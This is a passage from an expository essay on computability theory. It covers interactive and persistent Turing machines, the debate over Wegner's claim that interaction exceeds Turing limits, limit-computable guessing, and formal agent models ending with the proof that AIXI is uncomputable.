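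Middelburg lists seven properties of a classical algorithm and works out what becomes of each when the problem is interactive:

| Classical algorithm | Interactive algorithm |
|---|---|
| A finite text expresses behaviour that solves every case of the problem | unchanged |
| Apart from the initial and final steps, each step performs an elementary operation or checks a condition | a step may also take input or give output |
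| Exactly one step can follow an operation | at least one step can follow |
| One step can follow each outcome of a check | unchanged |
| The initial step takes an input | unchanged |
| If the input has a correct output, the run reaches a final step after finitely many steps and gives one | the same holds for every finite sequence of inputs, counting from the last input |
| Every step is precise and takes a finite time | unchanged |

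Unlike an algorithm that halts, one that keeps taking input has an input step after every output step, and each output has to be correct for the inputs received so far.

So the halting condition still applies, but only to finite sequences of requests. If a customer makes exactly four requests, the run must end finitely many steps after the fourth, but if the requests never stop, the run need not end. Formally, a run is divergent if, after some point, it goes on for ever taking internal steps without another exchange. All other runs are convergent, including the endless run of a booking system that exchanged data with its customers for ever. Such a system resembles one of Turing's circle-free machines, with exchanges in place of digits.

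The formal version also provides a way to take input, which Knuth's rule *f* lacked. Besides ordinary operations, which turn the current data into new data, it has an operation that takes both the current data and the latest input. In the balance example, this operation would combine the stored 50 with the request "withdraw 60". The program is a finite diagram of steps and arrows, and a run continues forever by repeating a loop in it.

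One might try to avoid interaction by supplying all the inputs at the start, for example by replacing the latch with a machine that receives the infinite sequence and copies it out one place late. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner object that the inputs generally do not exist yet. A customer whose withdrawal the machine refuses may deposit more money because of the refusal, so the third input depends on the second output. Middelburg adds that an infinite sequence has no finite representation in general, whereas an algorithm's data ought to have one. Middelburg also argues that no non-interactive algorithm can imitate an interactive one step for step, but this follows rather directly from a definition that forbids matching a step of interaction with an internal step. Middelburg conjectures that the imitation would be possible if that rule were relaxed.

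### Interaction in the middle of a step

Persistent Turing machines and Middelburg's algorithms finish one reply before taking the next input. Many real procedures take new input before they finish replying. Gurevich's original postulates did not cover interaction between an algorithm and its surroundings during a step. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (Blass, Gurevich and colleagues, 2007) extended them to include it.

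In this account, an algorithm interacts by sending queries to its environment, meaning everything outside the algorithm, and receiving replies. For example, to evaluate *g*(*f*(7)) when the environment supplies the values of both *f* and *g*, the algorithm queries the environment for *f*(7), receives some value *a*, and then queries it for *g*(*a*). A programmer would normally think of this as one step, though it could be split into several.

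A step therefore has phases. The algorithm works out as much as it can from its current state, sends any queries that result, and pauses. When one or more replies arrive, it works out what it can with the new information, perhaps sends more queries, and pauses again. Eventually it has enough information to complete the step, either by changing its state or by failing. "Small-step" means that the work in any one step, including queries, has a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the size of the state.

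In earlier work, Blass and Gurevich required an algorithm to wait for every reply before completing a step, and to ignore the order in which the replies came. The 2007 paper drops both requirements because of cases like that of a broker who offers a block of shares to two clients. Both want the whole block, and the broker sells to the client whose message arrives first. Stamping each message with its time of arrival wouldn't help, since the broker would have to wait for both messages to compare the stamps. In fact the broker acts on the first message without knowing whether another will come. Blass and colleagues therefore represent what the algorithm learns during a step as a history, which records the replies to its queries and the order in which they arrived, allowing for ties.

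The companion paper, *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms II*, extends abstract state machines so that a program can refer to the order of replies and finish a step with some queries unanswered. As with the original postulates, every algorithm that satisfies the new ones is equivalent to a machine of the matching kind. The new postulates still include no final state, so a run can continue as long as there are steps to take.

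### Coin flips and other choices

Some procedures leave a choice open or call for a random number. Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, holds that algorithms are deterministic and that "nondeterministic algorithm" is, strictly speaking, a contradiction in terms. An algorithm cannot flip a coin, so it sends a query to its environment, which replies with the choice or the random number.

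One example is an ancient ruler-and-compass construction that starts with a circle centred at *p* and a point *q* outside it, and draws a line through *q* that touches the circle. The construction finds the midpoint *r* between *p* and *q*, draws a second circle around *r* through *q*, chooses a point *s* where the two circles meet, and draws the line through *q* and *s*. If the first circle has radius 3 and its centre at (0, 0), and *q* is (5, 0), the circles meet at (1.8, 2.4) and (1.8, −2.4). Either point gives a correct line, and the instructions don't specify which to use. Gurevich's program queries the environment for a meeting point and then checks that the reply lies on both circles. It can't check the reply by asking again, because the environment might give the other point the second time.

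A random test for prime numbers works in a similar way. If *n* is prime and *a* is a whole number from 2 to *n* − 2, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*. The program requests a random *a* from the environment and computes the remainder. If the remainder isn't 1, *n* is not prime. Otherwise the program tries again, up to a fixed number of times. For *n* = 15, the reply 2 gives remainder 4, which shows that 15 is composite, but the reply 4 gives remainder 1, which does not. Only 4 and 11 of the twelve possible replies give remainder 1, so the probability that three independent draws all fail to show that 15 is composite is 1/216. The program specifies what to do with every reply, but not which reply will come.

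Gurevich argues that allowing for choices by letting a state have several possible successors would lose information. Suppose that a cash machine asks for a PIN in one case and a date of birth in another, and ends up in the same state either way. A list of states before and after would be identical in both cases, even though the customer was asked different questions. In Gurevich's view, even Euclid's algorithm interacts with something outside it, because its text calls for a remainder without including instructions for finding one.

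In 2025, Gurevich and Andreas Blass were preparing a much shorter version of their theory that somewhat expands the three original postulates. The full paper does not seem to have appeared yet. *A Behavioural Theory of Probabilistic Algorithms Using Probabilistic Abstract State Machines* (2026) takes a different approach to chance by making randomness part of the algorithm. Each state has a probability distribution over its possible successors, and a run draws each next state from that distribution.

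These approaches differ on what it means for an algorithm to control an agent that sometimes acts at random. On Gurevich's account, the algorithm and the environment's replies together determine the action. On the 2026 account, the algorithm alone determines how likely each action is, and nothing determines which one occurs.

### Disagreements about the definition

Middelburg sees "no consensus" on which properties characterise interactive algorithms. Middelburg considers the earlier postulates of Blass and Gurevich the only detailed answer in the literature, but finds it unclear how some of the choices behind them affect their generality. Middelburg also leaves open whether an interactive algorithm has to be deterministic, a question Gurevich considers settled.

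The sharpest dispute is over how much persistent Turing machines cover. Goldin, Smolka and colleagues hypothesize that these machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation, much as the Church–Turing thesis holds that Turing machines capture calculation by fixed rules. Blass and colleagues object to a similar claim by Goldin and Wegner, that a persistent Turing machine can perform any sequential interactive computation. They point out that an interactive abstract state machine can imitate a persistent Turing machine step for step, but a persistent Turing machine can't always do the same in return. In the tangent construction, drawing a circle is a single step, but a persistent Turing machine would have to encode the circle as a string of symbols and work through it cell by cell.

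Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "perform". A translation into strings may preserve the exchanges a machine can have with its surroundings, which the hypothesis is about, but it destroys the steps in between, which the objection is about. Ordinary Turing machines also lose the intermediate steps when they simulate Euclid's algorithm.

Nobody in this debate requires an interactive algorithm to stop while inputs keep arriving.

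### What "may not halt" amounts to

A procedure can run forever because requests keep coming or because it gets stuck on one of them. Goldin's group and Middelburg treat only getting stuck as a failure. The balance machine has a finite rule table, and each reply takes one addition or subtraction and perhaps a comparison, so the machine always finishes replying. It runs forever if requests keep coming. Each macrostep would satisfy Knuth's finiteness requirement, even though the machine as a whole is what Knuth calls a reactive process.

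The LessWrong objection was about the fetch-execute cycle, whose closest counterpart here is a universal persistent Turing machine. As Erkens describes it, this machine receives the description of another persistent machine in its first macrostep and stores it on its work tape. From then on it replies to each input as the other machine would. Its own rule table is finite and fixed, but whether it always replies depends on the description it received. It answers every request if given the correct balance machine, but gets stuck at a balance of 40 if given the faulty one. Similarly, a desktop computer's processor keeps fetching instructions whether the program in memory is serving customers or caught in an endless loop, so a cycle that never halts doesn't show whether the computer is working.

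No general test can determine whether a persistent machine will always reply. Given any Turing machine *M* and input *x*, one can build a persistent machine that responds to every request by running *M* on *x* and then printing "done". This machine replies to every request if and only if *M* halts on *x*, so a general test for persistent machines would solve the halting problem. A proof may still be easy for a particular machine, as it is for the balance machine.

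A defender of the LessWrong description can therefore keep the word "algorithm", as long as it covers interactive algorithms. To show that the algorithm also does its job, the defender would have to prove that each reply arrives after finitely many steps. That proof has to be about the program in memory, because the cycle is the same for every program.

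## Can a machine that never halts do more than an algorithm can?

Some computer scientists hold that machines that run forever can solve problems that no algorithm can. Some of them argue that a machine can draw on the world around it by interacting with it, taking input while it runs. Others argue that a machine that never has to stop can guess an answer straight away and correct it later.

### Wegner's argument from interaction

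The claim about interaction comes mainly from Peter Wegner, who introduced persistent Turing machines with Dina Goldin. In *Tutorial Notes* (1995), Wegner presented Turing machines with added input actions as a counterexample to the Church-Turing hypothesis. He set out the argument at length in 1997.

An ordinary Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts. Wegner's interaction machines can also take input and give output while they run. Wegner argued that no finite tape can replace that input, because whatever tape you prepare, the person at the keyboard can type one more character than it holds. There are also more infinite sequences of 0s and 1s than finite tapes. You can number all the finite tapes 1, 2, 3 and so on, but any numbered list of infinite sequences leaves some out, because you can build a missing sequence from the list, just as *g* was built from a list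 of functions.

One of Wegner's examples of a task beyond algorithms was driving home from work, which Goldin and Wegner (2002) worked out in detail in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*. An automatic car has to get from work to home, guided by a series of signals that a computer sends to its controls. If the computer must produce the whole series before the car sets off, it needs a map with every pothole and grain of sand, because small things can alter the car's course. It also needs to know the weather along the way and the movements of every pedestrian and driver the car might meet. Goldin and Wegner consider it fatalism to assume that anyone could calculate human actions in advance, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the task. A car with a video camera can steer by what is in front of it, and they infer that interaction solves a wider class of problems than algorithms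 do.

The example shows the value of a camera, but not the need for a computer that is more than a Turing machine. The first car's signals have to be chosen before the events on the road happen, while the second car's computer receives information as they happen, so the cars differ in the information available as well as in the type of machine. An interaction machine without a camera would do as badly as the first car. At each moment, the second car's computer has a finite record of images and has to work out one set of signals from it. Nothing in the example suggests that a classical algorithm couldn't do that calculation.

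The point about infinite sequences has a different weakness. Burgin (2007), in *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation*, notes that finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, are weaker than Turing machines. Yet some finite automata read infinite sequences. If that were enough to make a machine more powerful than a Turing machine, these automata would qualify. Burgin resolves this by letting Turing machines read infinite sequences too, one finite piece at a time.

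### The novice between two chess masters

Wegner also described a machine that only repeats its input, and argued that even this machine has richer behaviour than a Turing machine. He illustrated this with a novice who doesn't know chess but plays two masters at once. The novice plays Black against the first master and White against the second, and copies each master's moves onto the other board, so the masters are in effect playing each other. If one master wins, the novice loses one game and wins the other. If the masters draw, the novice draws both games. Either way, the novice scores one point out of two.

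The novice looks like a strong player to the first master, who doesn't know about the second board. An algorithm controls the novice in the plainest sense, since the rule "copy the latest move onto the other board" determines every move the novice makes. But the skill belongs to the masters. If a beginner took the second master's place, the novice would follow the same rule and play the first master like a beginner. Like the fetch-execute cycle, the rule correctly describes what controls the player but barely helps predict how well the player will do.

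### Where an uncomputable output has to come from

An infinite stream is computable if some Turing machine, given any *n*, halts with the *n*th item. As before, *f*(*i*, *w*) = (*o*, *w′*) is the rule by which a persistent machine turns a request and its work tape into a reply and a new work tape. If *f* is computable, which means that the machine always finishes its reply, and the input stream *i*₁, *i*₂, *i*₃, … is computable too, then the output stream is also computable.

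To find the *n*th output, we start with the blank work tape *w*₀. We calculate *i*₁ and then *f*(*i*₁, *w*₀), which gives *o*₁ and *w*₁. Next we calculate *i*₂ and then *f*(*i*₂, *w*₁), which gives *o*₂ and *w*₂. We continue until we reach *o*ₙ, having calculated *n* inputs and *n* replies. Each of these calculations halts, so the whole procedure halts, and it works for every *n*.

In real interaction the inputs often depend on earlier outputs, but this makes no difference as long as the dependence is computable. Suppose a customer of the balance machine always tries to withdraw 60, except that after a refusal the customer deposits 50:

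| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| withdraw 60 | refused |
| deposit 50 | 50 |
| withdraw 60 | refused |
| deposit 50 | 100 |
| withdraw 60 | 40 |
| withdraw 60 | refused |

Nobody could list the requests without working out the replies, but working out both together, one row at a time, is easy. The same is true for any environment that follows a computable rule, even one with its own memory.

So if every reply is computable but the output stream is not, the input must have contained something uncomputable. Such streams exist mathematically. For example, if all the Turing machines are numbered, the *n*th item can be 1 if machine *n* halts on a blank tape and 0 if it doesn't. If Wegner's echoing machine received this stream, its output would be uncomputable only because its input was.

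An endless series of fair coin flips would also produce an uncomputable stream with probability 1, because there are only countably many Turing machines and therefore only countably many computable streams. But the flips would almost certainly not help decide which programs halt, so an uncomputable output need not be useful or clever. No one could tell that a stream was uncomputable from the part that had arrived so far, because any finite sequence can be produced by a program that contains it as a list.

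Burgin also proved that if finitely many ordinary machines interact, and another ordinary machine organises when and where they exchange data, the group can do nothing that a single Turing machine cannot. Burgin found five ways a group could exceed this limit. One of the machines may be more powerful than a Turing machine, start with uncomputable data, or communicate with something more powerful. Alternatively, there may be no computable pattern to when the machines exchange data, or to where they write it.

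Burgin illustrates the effect of timing with two machines that share an output tape, one writing only 0s and the other only 1s. If they stay synchronized, the tape reads 101010 and so on. If one can fall behind by any amount at any stage, the sequence may be uncomputable. Since each machine writes only its own digit, any uncomputability comes from the delays, which count as another input in the proof above.

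### Replies to Wegner

*Are there new models of computation?* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007) answers Wegner with a thought experiment about a teletype, an old device that could punch keystrokes onto paper tape. A computer starts with a simple learning program, and people teach it by typing on the teletype, which records every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, someone feeds the tape to a second, identical computer with the same starting program. The second computer goes through the same states and gives the same outputs, although its entire input was on the tape before it started.

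They also show how to turn an ordinary Turing machine with separate input, output and working tapes into a persistent one. Wherever the rule table would send the machine to its halting state, they send it back to its starting state instead. The result is still a Turing machine, but it doesn't halt.

Goldin and Wegner had already raised an objection that applies to the replayed tape. If we replace the car's camera with a video of an earlier drive, the car will usually make mistakes. Replaying the keystrokes works only because the second computer repeats the first exactly. A slightly different computer would have given different replies, and its teachers would have typed something else. So the replay shows that interaction doesn't strengthen the computer's own calculations, but it doesn't make the input available any earlier.

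Cockshott and Michaelson accept that Wegner's distinction has some practical validity, to the extent that it amounts to the difference between a computer that takes input and one that doesn't. Suppose a new computer has a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, about half a million. If it never takes any input, everything it writes to the disk and sends out contains at most 2¹⁹ + 1 bits of information, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. The extra bit records whether the blank disk was all 0s or all 1s. A computer with a keyboard or a network connection can go past this limit because its disk fills up with information from outside.

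An earlier reply, Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, compares Wegner's definition of computability with the classical one and defends the classical thesis. Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, quotes their reason: "interaction machines cannot compute non-recursive functions". ("Non-recursive" means uncomputable.)

Ammon sides with Wegner, using the same construction of a total computable function missing from a given list. Ammon concludes that a system able to do this can come to do more than any machine fixed in advance, if it keeps interacting with its surroundings. But Ammon also notes that a Turing machine can carry out the construction. One fixed program can therefore supply a function missing from any such list, so supplying one doesn't take a system beyond what a fixed program can do. Ammon does not present the argument as a refutation of Church's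 thesis.

The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a commentary for students, criticizes Wegner for neither formally defining interaction machines nor proving that they can do more than algorithms. It also questions how interaction differs from several machines working at once, which Wegner considered algorithmic. If we model two machines that exchange messages, we have a closed system that an algorithm can describe. If we model only one of them and treat the other as its surroundings, we have an interaction machine. The machines behave the same either way, so it is hard to see how one description could have more computing power than the other.

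### An infinite chain of simple machines

In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines* (2012), Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin formally prove that a chain of very simple machines can accept any set of words. The chain has one machine for each word in the set. Each machine accepts its own word and passes any other word to the next machine. One such chain accepts the descriptions of all the Turing machines that never halt when given their own description, a set that no Turing machine can accept.

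The proof is correct, but the chain may need infinitely many machines. The chain is the same endless list of answers as before, with a small machine attached to each entry. Building it requires knowing which words belong to the set, and Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that for a set like this one, that means solving the halting problem first. They still deny that the chain gets its power from uncomputable information, because each machine is simple.

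The machines are simple, but it is hard to choose which ones to include. If a program could print their designs in order, a Turing machine could simulate the whole chain, so the chain would accept only what Turing machines can accept. No finite text can generate a chain that does more, so such a chain falls outside even a generous definition of an algorithm.

### Machines with advice

In *Beyond the Turing Limit*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001) agree with Wegner's critics that interaction alone cannot take a machine beyond Turing's limits. But they think real computers might go beyond those limits because people keep changing them. Owners install new software and hardware at times that no program determines in advance. In *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann model these changes using an interactive Turing machine with advice.

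Advice is a function that assigns a string of symbols to each whole number. At step *t* of its run, the machine may look up the advice for any number up to *t*. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann require the advice to depend only on the number, not on the machine's input, so it cannot be tailored to a question that has just come up. They also require its length to grow no faster than a fixed power of *t*, so it cannot contain the answers to all possible questions. They do not require the advice to be computable.

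With the right advice, a machine can solve a version of the halting problem. Suppose it has to find out whether a machine *M* halts when given its own description, which is *n* symbols long. There are only finitely many descriptions of that length. Among the machines that do halt on their own descriptions, one takes the longest, and the advice for *n* is the description of that machine. Now simulate *M* and the longest-running machine side by side, one step each at a time. If *M* halts first, or at the same step, the answer is "halts". If the longest-running machine halts while *M* is still going, *M* has outlasted every machine of its length that ever halts, so *M* never will. If the record for length *n* were 3,072 steps, for example, any machine still running at step 3,073 would run forever. The advice takes up only *n* symbols, yet it settles every case of that length. (If no machine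 of that length halts, the advice can name any machine that stops after one step.)

In terms of the proof about streams, advice is a second input stream, and the machine that reads it only does ordinary simulation. If the advice were computable, the machine's answers would be too. Since those answers are not computable, the advice is not computable either.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann apply the same idea to a model of the Internet in which computers join and leave, owners upgrade them, and messages take unpredictable times to arrive. They show that a single machine can imitate the whole network if its advice contains the list of computers, the upgrades and the delivery times. The advice could also include downloaded code, which the LessWrong reply emphasised.

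But this doesn't mean that the Internet can solve the halting problem. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that their results don't allow anyone to solve an undecidable problem chosen in advance. An observer could write down the upgrades as they happened and call the record advice, but nobody has a supply of advice about which programs halt. They add that an ordinary Turing machine can do anything the computers do in a limited time.

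The claim that real upgrades form an uncomputable stream is also an assumption. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann emphasise how unpredictable upgrades are, but a short program that nobody has found could still produce a stream that no observer can predict.

### Answers that may change

The claim about guessing does not depend on interaction. In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently studied machines that can change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer counts, but the machine gives no sign of which one is last. A function *f* is limit-computable if there is a computable function *g*(*x*, *t*) such that, for every *x*, the guesses *g*(*x*, 0), *g*(*x*, 1), *g*(*x*, 2) and so on all equal *f*(*x*) from some point on.

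The halting problem is limit-computable. Given a program, begin by answering "does not halt". Then simulate the program, and if it halts, change the answer to "halts". Here are the answers for the machine that adds one mark to the row 111, which halts at its fourth step, and for the altered version that prints 1s forever:

| Steps simulated | Adds one mark | Prints 1s forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | does not halt | does not halt |
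| 3 | does not halt | does not halt |
| 4 | halts | does not halt |
| 1,000,000 | halts | does not halt |

The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is right for every program. You can rely on "halts", but "does not halt" may still change. The table shows no difference between the two machines until the fourth step.

A better method of guessing would not remove this uncertainty. If a computable function gave, for each program, a number of steps after which the answer would never change, we could simulate the program for that many steps and read off the final answer. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Advice about the longest-running machine lets us solve it because the advice provides such a number.

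The longest-running halting machine of a given length is limit-computable. A program can start all the machines of that length together and always name the one that halted most recently. There are only finitely many of them, so its answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when the last one has halted.

### How far guessing reaches

The limit-computable problems are exactly those that a Turing machine could decide if it could look up correct answers to the halting problem. Logicians call this class Δ⁰₂. It includes every problem that an ordinary algorithm can decide, the halting problem, and many others, but not all problems. For example, no guessing machine can always settle on the right answer to whether a program halts on *every* input.

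Suppose a machine G, given any program, keeps guessing whether that program halts on every input, and eventually settles on the right answer. Let E be a program that, given a number *n*, runs G on E's own description and halts when it finds a "no" among G's guesses from the *n*th onwards. (A standard theorem allows a program to use its own description.) If G settles on "yes", it stops guessing "no" after some point, so E never halts when *n* is large, and "yes" is wrong. If G settles on "no", E finds a "no" whatever *n* is, so it halts on every input, and "no" is wrong. Therefore no such G exists.

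The computer scientist Peter Kugel suggested in the 1980s that intelligence may depend partly on processes of this kind, which go beyond computing in the classical sense but can still be modeled by ordinary computers. Learning from examples is a natural case. A learner who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will probably guess that each number is double the one before. But if the numbers are the most regions a circle can be divided into as points are added to its edge one at a time and joined by straight lines, the next number is 31, and the learner has to find another rule.

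Suppose a learner has a computable list of rules, each of which always gives an answer. After each example, it names the first rule on the list that fits all the examples so far. If a correct rule is on the list, only finitely many wrong ones come before it, and each eventually fails on some example. The learner therefore settles on a correct rule, but nothing signals that it has. No such list contains a rule for every total computable function, so a learner of this kind can't learn them all.

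This is a believable picture of learning, and some mathematically idealised agents are also limit-computable. But it doesn't show that a learner needs more than a Turing machine, because an ordinary program makes every guess.

### Why the Church–Turing thesis survives

The thesis is about what a person can work out by mechanically following fixed rules. Someone doing a sum has the answer when they finish, whereas someone following the halting-guess procedure for a program that never halts has the right answer from the start, but the rules never establish it. The guessing machine is an ordinary Turing machine and, like those of 1936, it runs without end. The difference is that people treat its latest output as a provisional answer.

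Cockshott and Michaelson propose a test for any system that is supposed to go beyond Turing machines. The system should at least decide some problem, such as halting, for which a Turing machine can confirm only one of the two answers, and someone must be able to build it. Anyone can build the halting guesser, but it fails the test because it never confirms "does not halt". A machine with the right advice would decide halting, but nobody knows how to obtain the advice.

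Burgin calls algorithms that are more powerful than Turing machines "super-recursive." Wegner and colleagues apply the term both to procedures that may take infinitely many steps and to procedures that consult an oracle, a hypothetical source of answers that may be uncomputable. The halting guesser, an example of the first kind, is a finite program that a universal machine can simulate step by step, so it is an algorithm by the definition quoted on LessWrong. But no universal machine can simulate an oracle for the halting problem. If an agent relied on such an oracle, the finite program that consulted it would only partly determine the agent's actions.

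### Words and mathematics

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, regards the dispute over interaction as a misunderstanding. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, he imagines someone spending a decade arguing that the Church–Turing thesis is false because Turing machines can't toast bread. He answers that a Turing machine connected to a toaster can make toast and handle the toaster's internal logic, just as one connected to a communication device can communicate. Aaronson thinks neither point would have surprised Turing.

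One reader, Vijay D'Silva, commented that the two sides were using the word "more" in different senses. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, make one of these senses explicit. They argue that interaction, real-time operation and several other features give a system more expressive power, meaning that it can represent more kinds of process and structure. They compare Turing machines to bricks and interactive systems to houses, since a house has windows and pipes and one cannot learn how to design it by studying bricks. But they also hold that none of these features lets a system compute an uncomputable function, so Aaronson could accept their view without changing his own.

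Both sides can therefore agree on everything the machine does and still disagree about whether an interactive procedure counts as an "algorithm", because they use the word differently. They can disagree in the same way about whether a machine has "solved" a problem if it settles on the right answer but no one can tell that it has.

Mathematically, computable replies to a computable input cannot add up to an uncomputable output. Wegner's claim to have a counterexample to the thesis therefore fails if it means that interaction alone makes an uncomputable function computable. Definitions and proofs cannot settle whether people, the weather or anything else actually supplies computers with an uncomputable stream, because that is a question about the physical world.

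Models of computation can also differ mathematically in a way that the usual statement of the thesis, about functions of whole numbers, does not cover. In another comment on Aaronson's post, Neel Krishnaswami described a task whose inputs are two procedures, each of which may answer "true", answer "false" or run forever. The task is to answer "true" if at least one of them does. A Turing machine that receives the text of both procedures can run them in alternate steps, so it will reach a "true" answer from one even if the other runs forever. The lambda calculus, a notation for functions, can compute the same functions of whole numbers as Turing machines. But a program in it can only run a procedure, not read its text, so if it begins with one that runs forever, it never gets to the other. Krishnaswami also gave a task that is possible in the lambda calculus but not for Turing machines, so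 when inputs can be procedures, neither model can do everything the other can.

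## What program do formal theories of agents assign to the agent?

The balance machine and the halting guesser have no goals. Theories of rational agents add a goal, usually to collect as much reward as possible, and define the best agent by the actions it takes. Such a definition does not guarantee that any program takes those actions, and no program does under the best-known definition.

### Agent function and agent program

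In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. The agent function maps everything an agent has observed and done so far to its next action. The agent program is a finite program that computes this function on some machine. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the minimax player and the table player have the same agent function but different agent programs.

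The most direct agent program is a table with one line for every possible history. A deterministic agent's past actions follow from what it observed, so the table only has to list sequences of percepts, the textbook's word for what an agent observes at one step. With 10 possible percepts there are 10 sequences of length one, 100 of length two, and so on. An agent that lives for 20 steps therefore needs

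10 + 10² + 10³ + … + 10²⁰ = 111,111,111,111,111,111,110

lines, or about 1.11 × 10²⁰. At one byte per line, the table would fill 111 million one-terabyte disks.

A short program may compute the same function. Suppose the percepts are the digits 0 to 9, and the agent turns left if the sum of the digits so far is even and right if it is odd. A program can do this by storing one bit and flipping it whenever an odd digit arrives. It fits on a line or two and works as well for 20 million steps as for 20.

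Nearly all agent functions, however, need a program about as long as their table. With two possible actions, a table of *N* lines can be filled in 2ᴺ ways, but fewer than 2ⁿ programs are shorter than *n* bits, so there are too few short programs to compute most of these functions.

If the agent's life has a fixed length, the table is finite, so every agent function has at least one agent program. If the agent's life has no end, the table has infinitely many lines and does not count as a program. We can number all the programs, but any numbered list of agent functions leaves some out, just as any numbered list of infinite sequences does. Most agent functions for an endless life therefore have no agent program.

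### The loop

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the agent a partner. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models a deterministic agent as a Turing machine that takes turns with its environment, which may be a second Turing machine. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes its percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each also has a private work tape. The agent's side of the exchange is a loop:

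1. Observe: read the latest percept.
2. Compute: work out an action from the percept and the work tape.
3. Act: write the action on the output tape and return to step 1.

The loop can run forever, but each pass through it must halt, or the agent will never act again. As with persistent Turing machines, there is no general test for whether every pass will halt.

A designer can avoid this problem by limiting the number of steps in each computation. If the computation reaches the limit without finishing, the agent stops it and takes a default action. Every pass then halts, but some of the actions will be defaults.

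### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
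|---|---|
| *π* | the agent, given as the probability of each next action after each history |
| *μ* | an environment, given as the probability of each next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward |
| *E* | all environments whose probabilities are computable and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | the total reward that the agent can expect in *μ* |
| *K*(*μ*) | the Kolmogorov complexity of *μ*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal machine |
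| Υ(*π*) | the agent's universal intelligence |

One of their environments is a playground slide. In cycle *k*, an agent at the bottom earns 2^(−*k*−4) for resting and nothing for climbing. In the cycle after a climb, it slides down and earns 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the number of that later cycle. Always resting earns a total of 1/16 (1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …), while alternately climbing and sliding earns 1/3 (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …). If the shortest program for the slide had 20 bits, the environment's weight would be about one in a million, so climbing instead of resting would raise the agent's score by less than a millionth.

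Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments matter most. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation.

Legg and Hutter require the environments to be computable, but they explicitly allow the agent *π* to be an incomputable function, or a person pressing buttons. They point out that if someone proved an upper limit on the score Υ for feasible machines, and people scored above it, people would have to have some incomputable element. They knew of no such limit. Υ is not computable, because *K* is not.

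The score also doesn't depend on how the agent works. Two programs with the same agent function get the same score, even if one is a clever algorithm and the other a gigantic table. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in such a table, and used it to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that a table with a high enough score is intelligent. But that table would have to contain far more than Block's conversations. The tic-tac-toe table would fail quickly, since *E* includes the game with its win condition reversed.

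### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before the score existed. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter *ξ* (xi), his symbol for a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program could produce. AIXI keeps every program that fits the history so far and gives each a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. It then considers all possible futures up to some horizon and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose the same way at every later step.

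In symbols, let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action, *e* a percept and *r* the reward in that percept. Then

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σₑ *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) · (*r* + *W*(*h*, *a*, *e*))

*W*(*h*) = maxₐ *Q*(*h*, *a*)

and AIXI's next action is the *a* with the largest *Q*(*h*, *a*). The quantity *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is *e*. *W* is the value of continuing as well as possible, and it is 0 beyond the horizon.

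Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5, and that AIXI looks one step ahead. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 of the total. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and the longer gives a reward of 1 for going right, AIXI goes left. If the next percept contradicts the shorter program, AIXI discards it and goes right from then on.

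This calculation includes all programs, so it runs into the halting problem. No algorithm can determine in general which programs will still produce a next percept, or when the sum is complete. That alone does not prove that AIXI is uncomputable, since another method might find the same actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) rules out any such method with an argument much like the one about the machine D.

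Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment program that runs it alongside the agent and gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives the full reward at every step forever. Since this environment is a program, it has some weight *w* greater than 0 in AIXI's mixture.

In the trap, AIXI earns nothing because it does what AIXI does, and it gradually learns to expect nothing. If the environment is the trap, departing from AIXI's actions earns the full reward of 1, so the expected value of departing is always at least *w*. Eventually the value AIXI expects from carrying on falls below *w*, and its own rule then requires it to depart from what AIXI does. This is a contradiction, so no program computes AIXI's actions.

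The theorem holds whichever universal machine sets the weights. If AIXI's lifetime is finite, the theorem holds only in the sense that no single program can take the length of the lifetime as input and always produce the right table of actions. For any particular length, such as 20 steps, some finite table contains all of AIXI's actions, and that table is a program.

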